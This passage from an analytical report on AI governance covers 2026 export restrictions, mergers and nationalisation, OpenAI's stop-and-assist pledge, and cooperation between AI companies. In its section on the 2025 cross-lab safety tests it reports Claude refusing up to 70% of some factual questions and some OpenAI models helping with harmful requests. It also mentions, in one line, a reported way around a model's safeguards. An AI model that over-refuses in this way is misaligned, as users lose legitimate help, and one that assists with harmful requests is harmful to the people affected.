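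Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, said the administration would keep the models from US allies in the G7, a group of rich democracies. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said this followed a review of national security concerns.

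The order stopped foreigners from using a product and did not concern mergers or shared tests. But if a government can prevent a Canadian engineer in San Francisco from using the model she works on, any American company would need that government's continuing permission to run a joint laboratory with foreign partners. Those partners would have to consider that they might lose access overnight.

The motive for the restriction is less clear than in the Manus case. The Cairo Review connected it with a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, while *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) stated that the Commerce Department had never explained it. Because the order treated Canada and China alike, fear of leaks or misuse explains it better than fear of one rival's gains. The order lasted only 18 days, so it is poor evidence of a settled policy against sharing with allies.

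### Mergers at home and abroad

Neither government owned the company it was restricting, which shows that a state can block foreign deals without nationalising anyone. Nationalisation would add little to that power, but it would change who proposes the deals. Private companies keep looking for foreign partners and sometimes find them before officials object, as Meta and Manus did. If the government ran the developer, a foreign merger could not begin until an official was willing to suggest it.

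Nationalisation should make mergers easier at home. A government can change competition law, compensate shareholders and choose who will be in charge, which removes many of the obstacles that rival companies face. Government intervention usually helped in the simulated races described earlier, but no government has yet merged its leading AI developers.

Radio is an older example of a government encouraging a merger at home while blocking one abroad. In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. American naval officers objected, and General Electric instead created the Radio Corporation of America, which took over Marconi's American business. Other large American companies soon joined and shared their patents. The new company's rules limited foreigners to 20% of the shares. Even here, the government got what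 it wanted without owning the company.

The formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how a domestic merger could affect safety. Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, μ is 1, and each has an enmity of 0.5 toward the others. The chance of a safe outcome is 40%. If the four Americans merge and nothing else changes, the two remaining teams take every precaution. If the merger also frightens China and enmity rises to 1 on both sides, the chance is 50%, up from 40%. If enmity started at 0.3, the same merger and rise in enmity to 1 would reduce the chance from 67% to 50%. A domestic merger could therefore make the world less safe if the race was fairly friendly before the government stepped in.

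Nationalisation might still make it easier for rival states to agree to slow AI development, even if it makes them less likely to merge their projects. A government that promises a foreign rival it will limit training runs has to make every private developer comply, and the rival has to check all of them. If there is only one national project, the government can keep its promise with a single order, and inspectors have fewer sites to visit.

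## AI companies and each other: the promise to assist a rival, and what was done

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small non-profit and now the company behind ChatGPT, promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. No government seems to have made the same offer to a rival's AI project. People who expect companies to cooperate more readily than states can cite this clause, although OpenAI left most of its terms unspecified.

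### The terms of the promise

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe AGI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an organisation that really felt this way would have an enmity of zero toward any rival that shared its values, and should accept any merger that was safer than racing, even one that left it with no control.

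OpenAI suggested that the promise might apply if, for example, a rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it did not specify whose estimate would count. If a rival put its own chance at 60% and OpenAI put it at 40%, OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its word. The example is also hard to apply when several projects are close to success at the same time. If OpenAI gave a rival a 55% chance and itself 50%, it could argue for or against stepping aside.

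OpenAI would presumably have judged its rival's values too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's risks, according to The Information. Their concern about those risks might make Anthropic look like the obvious candidate for help, but the disagreement could also lead each company to sincerely believe that the other was not careful enough to deserve it.

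"Assisting" a rival could mean lending it a few safety researchers, which would be a small sacrifice for OpenAI. It could also mean handing over OpenAI's model weights and computing power, which would amount to a merger with the rival in charge. OpenAI planned to settle the terms in "case-by-case agreements", which it would have had to negotiate late in a race, when both sides had the most to lose.

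No rival signed OpenAI's charter, so one that OpenAI refused to help would probably have had no contract to enforce. OpenAI's board could have tried to make the company keep its promise. But Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he returned five days later after employees protested. Since the board could not replace its chief executive, it would have had trouble making the whole company stop competing.

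OpenAI defined AGI more exactly when money depended on it. Under a long-standing agreement, Microsoft, its largest backer, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes how the companies tried to specify when that would be. One agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies apparently dropped the provision in April 2026. OpenAI never added a profit test or a panel to the stop-and-assist clause, although stepping aside for a rival would have been a far bigger decision.

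### The principles of April 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the features that gave the company good incentives, along with a cap on what shareholders could earn. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

The promise does not appear in the principles OpenAI published on 26 April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in that it could apply while OpenAI was ahead. But it would let OpenAI keep competing, and OpenAI would decide when such a period had begun.

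Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, because the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June 2026. OpenAI has neither repeated the promise nor withdrawn it. Altman said the company would be open about how and why its principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the promise.

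Money is a likely reason. In 2018 OpenAI had no shareholders who would lose anything if it stepped aside. Desmarais reported that by April 2026 Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Investors who had paid such prices would be unlikely to accept the company ceasing to compete just as AGI came within reach.

### The merger proposal of November 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic did briefly discuss a merger. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. A few days later, The Information reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about combining the companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman.

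Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on the board during the talks, described them under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI and Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. The board held a call that weekend with Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants were excited about the idea but raised practical problems, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended almost at once. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had opposed the merger, he answered, "I just didn't want to."

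Sutskever remembered the other board members, especially Helen Toner, as much more supportive of the merger. Toner disputed this, and Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as saying that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the others' support. At the trial in 2026, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026) in The Verge. Both could be telling the truth as they remember it, since a willingness to discuss a merger can look like support to someone who hates the idea.

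Marketing AI Institute suggests that the practical obstacles to a merger probably involved the companies' agreements with investors. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since a merger would have made three competing cloud companies part-owners of the same developer. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had recently agreed to invest billions in Anthropic. OpenAI's staff were another obstacle, because more than 700 of about 770 employees soon threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Anthropic might have gained control of a company that had lost most of its researchers.

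Companies can propose a merger quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing one within about two days of Altman's dismissal, while Britain and the United States took almost two years to agree on terms for the bomb. But the companies' talks are weak evidence that companies will merge for the sake of safety. OpenAI's board was in a crisis and needed a chief executive, and Sutskever did not mention the charter's promise in his account of the talks.

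### Cooperation short of a merger

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. This counts as sharing incident reports, the lowest of the five degrees of joining forces. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the members share, because publishing a warning about a weakness could help people exploit it.

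That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In August, each let the other publish its findings, including unflattering ones. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on many tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced its mistakes but also its usefulness.

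The exchange reached the second degree, testing each other's models, but it covered only models already available to the public, so neither company learned much about how far ahead the other was. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier, but it would also reveal more about each company's position, which can make a close race more dangerous.

Rivals trade computing power, the third degree, more freely. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. OpenAI also rents computing power from Google. These are commercial sales, and the buyer does not have to share its research with the seller. Still, Google is supplying its competitors with something they need to beat it, while American export controls are meant to keep China from getting the same kind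 of help. Google can accept this partly because losing customers to Anthropic would be much less serious than losing a war, which is what governments fear.

Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI goes further than any of these. Microsoft develops its own AI models, yet according to Willison it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. An earlier version of the agreement also covered OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, until 2030 or until the expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The arrangement falls somewhere between sharing computing power and pooling a programme under separate controls. A government would find it hard to give a rival such access, because it could not rely on a court to enforce the limits. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer before it became much of a competitor, so the deal does not show that two established rivals would agree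 to the same terms.

### The statement on cryptography

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years early.

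The companies had been talking to the government since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs paused.

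Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, gave more detail from The New York Times. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked the two companies for the pause weeks earlier, and wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. On 8 December the NSA objected to the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Exactly what the agency asked for is still in dispute.

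In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They were cooperating both to warn the public and to defend their freedom to continue their research.

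*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement rare, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the administration had coordinated their statements after a week of confusing warnings. The companies said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already backed the NSA's call on 2 December for faster encryption upgrades. These statements show that competitors can act together on a shared danger when their government is involved, but not that they would have done so without it.

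Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other very little. Nothing in their statement suggests that either company showed the other how it found the weaknesses, so the episode belongs to the first degree.

| What the companies did | Degree of joining forces | What they handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, information sharing | Sharing incident reports | Warnings about threats and weaknesses |
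| OpenAI and Anthropic, safety tests in 2025 | Testing each other's models | Access to released models with fewer safeguards |
| Google's computing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI | Sharing computing power | Use of chips, in return for money |
| Microsoft's licence from OpenAI | Between sharing computing power and pooling a programme | Models, products and, for a time, research methods |
| Joint statement on cryptography | Sharing incident reports | A public warning, with the methods kept secret |
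| Merger proposal of November 2023 | One project under joint control | Nothing, because the talks failed |

### What holds companies back

Competition law gets stricter as companies cooperate more closely. Competitors can usually share warnings about dangerous weaknesses, as long as they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or product plans. Merging is much harder. American merger guidelines issued in 2023 measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Five equal companies would score 2,000, and if two of them merged, the score would rise to 2,800. The guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so these two companies would have to overcome that presumption.

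An agreement to slow down could also be illegal, because competitors are not normally allowed to agree to restrict supply. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. OpenAI could lawfully have left the race on its own, but the "case-by-case agreements" in its charter might have needed a competition lawyer's approval.

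A government can remove some of these obstacles. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also protects companies from competition law when they make certain voluntary agreements for national defence. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies, and it could do something similar for AI safety. Officials could also ask each company separately to pause, as they reportedly did over cryptography, so the companies would not need to make a deal with each other.

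Investors can also discourage companies from helping rivals. OpenAI's leaders discussed asking new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors, according to messages quoted in *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, planned to ask one potential investor to agree to such a condition. An investor who backs only one developer has more to lose if a rival gets ahead, and so has a stronger reason to oppose helping that rival.

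Personal history adds to the rivalry between AI companies. Musk helped to found OpenAI and now competes with it through his own company, xAI. OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was mainly meant to undermine a competitor. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with Altman after a three-week trial in 2026. Former OpenAI leaders also founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI in 2024. People who disagreed about how to develop AI safely have often responded by creating another competitor, the opposite of what the stop-and-assist clause was meant to achieve.

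Sutskever's testimony suggests that some AI companies distrust each other's motives as much as their methods. He expected that whoever ended up controlling AGI would probably be very good at gaining power, and compared choosing that person to choosing "between different politicians". A founder who sees it that way has a reason to refuse even a generous merger offer.

Trade secrets are a more ordinary problem. In August 2025, the same month the two companies published their safety tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, but said OpenAI could keep access for safety testing. The companies could cooperate on safety because they could keep it fairly separate from the rest of their work, and a merger would remove that separation.

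Companies also compete for the government's business. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal on 28 February, Desmarais reported. A company that takes a stand on safety may lose the work to a rival. Common terms for the leading developers would reduce this danger, but the White House Accord does not require them to support each other in disputes with the government.

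### Mergers under one owner

No two frontier AI developers with separate owners appear to have merged by December 2026. The best-known merger of major AI labs took place inside Google, which combined its Google Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, which made a merger possible, but it kept the two labs separate for nine years. It combined them less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and this outside threat seems to have made the merger urgent.

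Musk's xAI bought his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. Neither deal joined two competing AI developers.

Microsoft came closer to absorbing a rival in March 2024, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. British regulators decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. Inflection was struggling to keep up with the leaders, and Microsoft was much richer, so it was clear who would be in charge. The American and British bomb projects had merged on similarly unequal terms. No two evenly matched AI companies have yet given up their independence to make AGI safer.

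### Bostrom's alternative: sell shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks rivals could get some of the benefits of a merger by owning shares in the same company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Foreign rivals could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. They would then receive part of the profits if the company succeeded, and would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

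He contrasts this with an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population that lives elsewhere. He estimates that control of such a project would be even more unequal than share ownership. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and control of an American project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say.

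Bostrom's plan is also easier to start than a merger of state projects. It uses existing company law, needs much less public money and does not require governments to staff a laboratory together. He thinks an international laboratory would have serious trouble preventing espionage. Shareholders do not need to see the model weights, which reduces that risk.

The formula from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that even small ownership stakes could help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries are racing with capabilities drawn between 0 and 0.8, and each has an enmity of 0.5. Of that enmity, 0.2 comes from the profits a country would miss by losing, and 0.3 from the fear that the winner would coerce it. The chance of a safe outcome is 80%. If each country owns a fifth of the other's project, it keeps 80% of its own profits if it wins and gets 20% of its rival's if it loses. The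 enmity from missed profits then falls to 0.12 and the total to 0.42, which raises the chance of a safe outcome to about 95%, or 91% after allowing for the profits the winner has to share. Dividends would not reduce the fear of coercion.

Voting rights might ease that fear, but Bostrom's plan could leave foreigners with very few votes. He suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. A country that owned 20% of the company in the lowest class would have a fiftieth as many votes as founders who owned 1% in the highest. He offers these figures only as an illustration, and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But the American government would have a strong incentive to keep the shares with the most votes among owners it trusts, for the same reasons that it might refuse a merger.

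Bostrom accepts that such a stake would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though he thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He also acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its projects for one run jointly by governments than for an American company. Selling shares may be a poor substitute for a merger if the aim is to end the race altogether.

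The most serious objection is that a government could still seize the company. Bostrom expects the temptation to grow if AGI brings enormous profits or becomes central to national security. AI companies may also have fewer allies than defence contractors, because they employ fewer people for their size and voters may blame them for lost jobs. The same commitment problem arises here, because a foreign investor would have to trust the American government to leave the company alone just when seizing it became most attractive.

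Bostrom suggests several ways to protect the company from seizure by the United States. The country could promise in treaties not to nationalise it, and wealthy and powerful American shareholders would have a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would stop working unless enough of those governments regularly sent approval.

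Bostrom's protections have drawbacks. Keeping copies of the weights in more countries would give thieves more places to steal them from, and the United States would have to let foreign governments switch off computers on its own soil. It might also find a way to replace the locked hardware after a seizure. The protections would make seizure slower and more expensive, which could be enough to deter a government that was only mildly tempted, but they would be less likely to deter one that believed it was about to lose a war.

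A government can also exclude foreigners without seizing anything. Bostrom recognises that the United States might restrict sales of the most capable AI, and in June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models for 18 days. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept their shares during that time but had no right to use the models.
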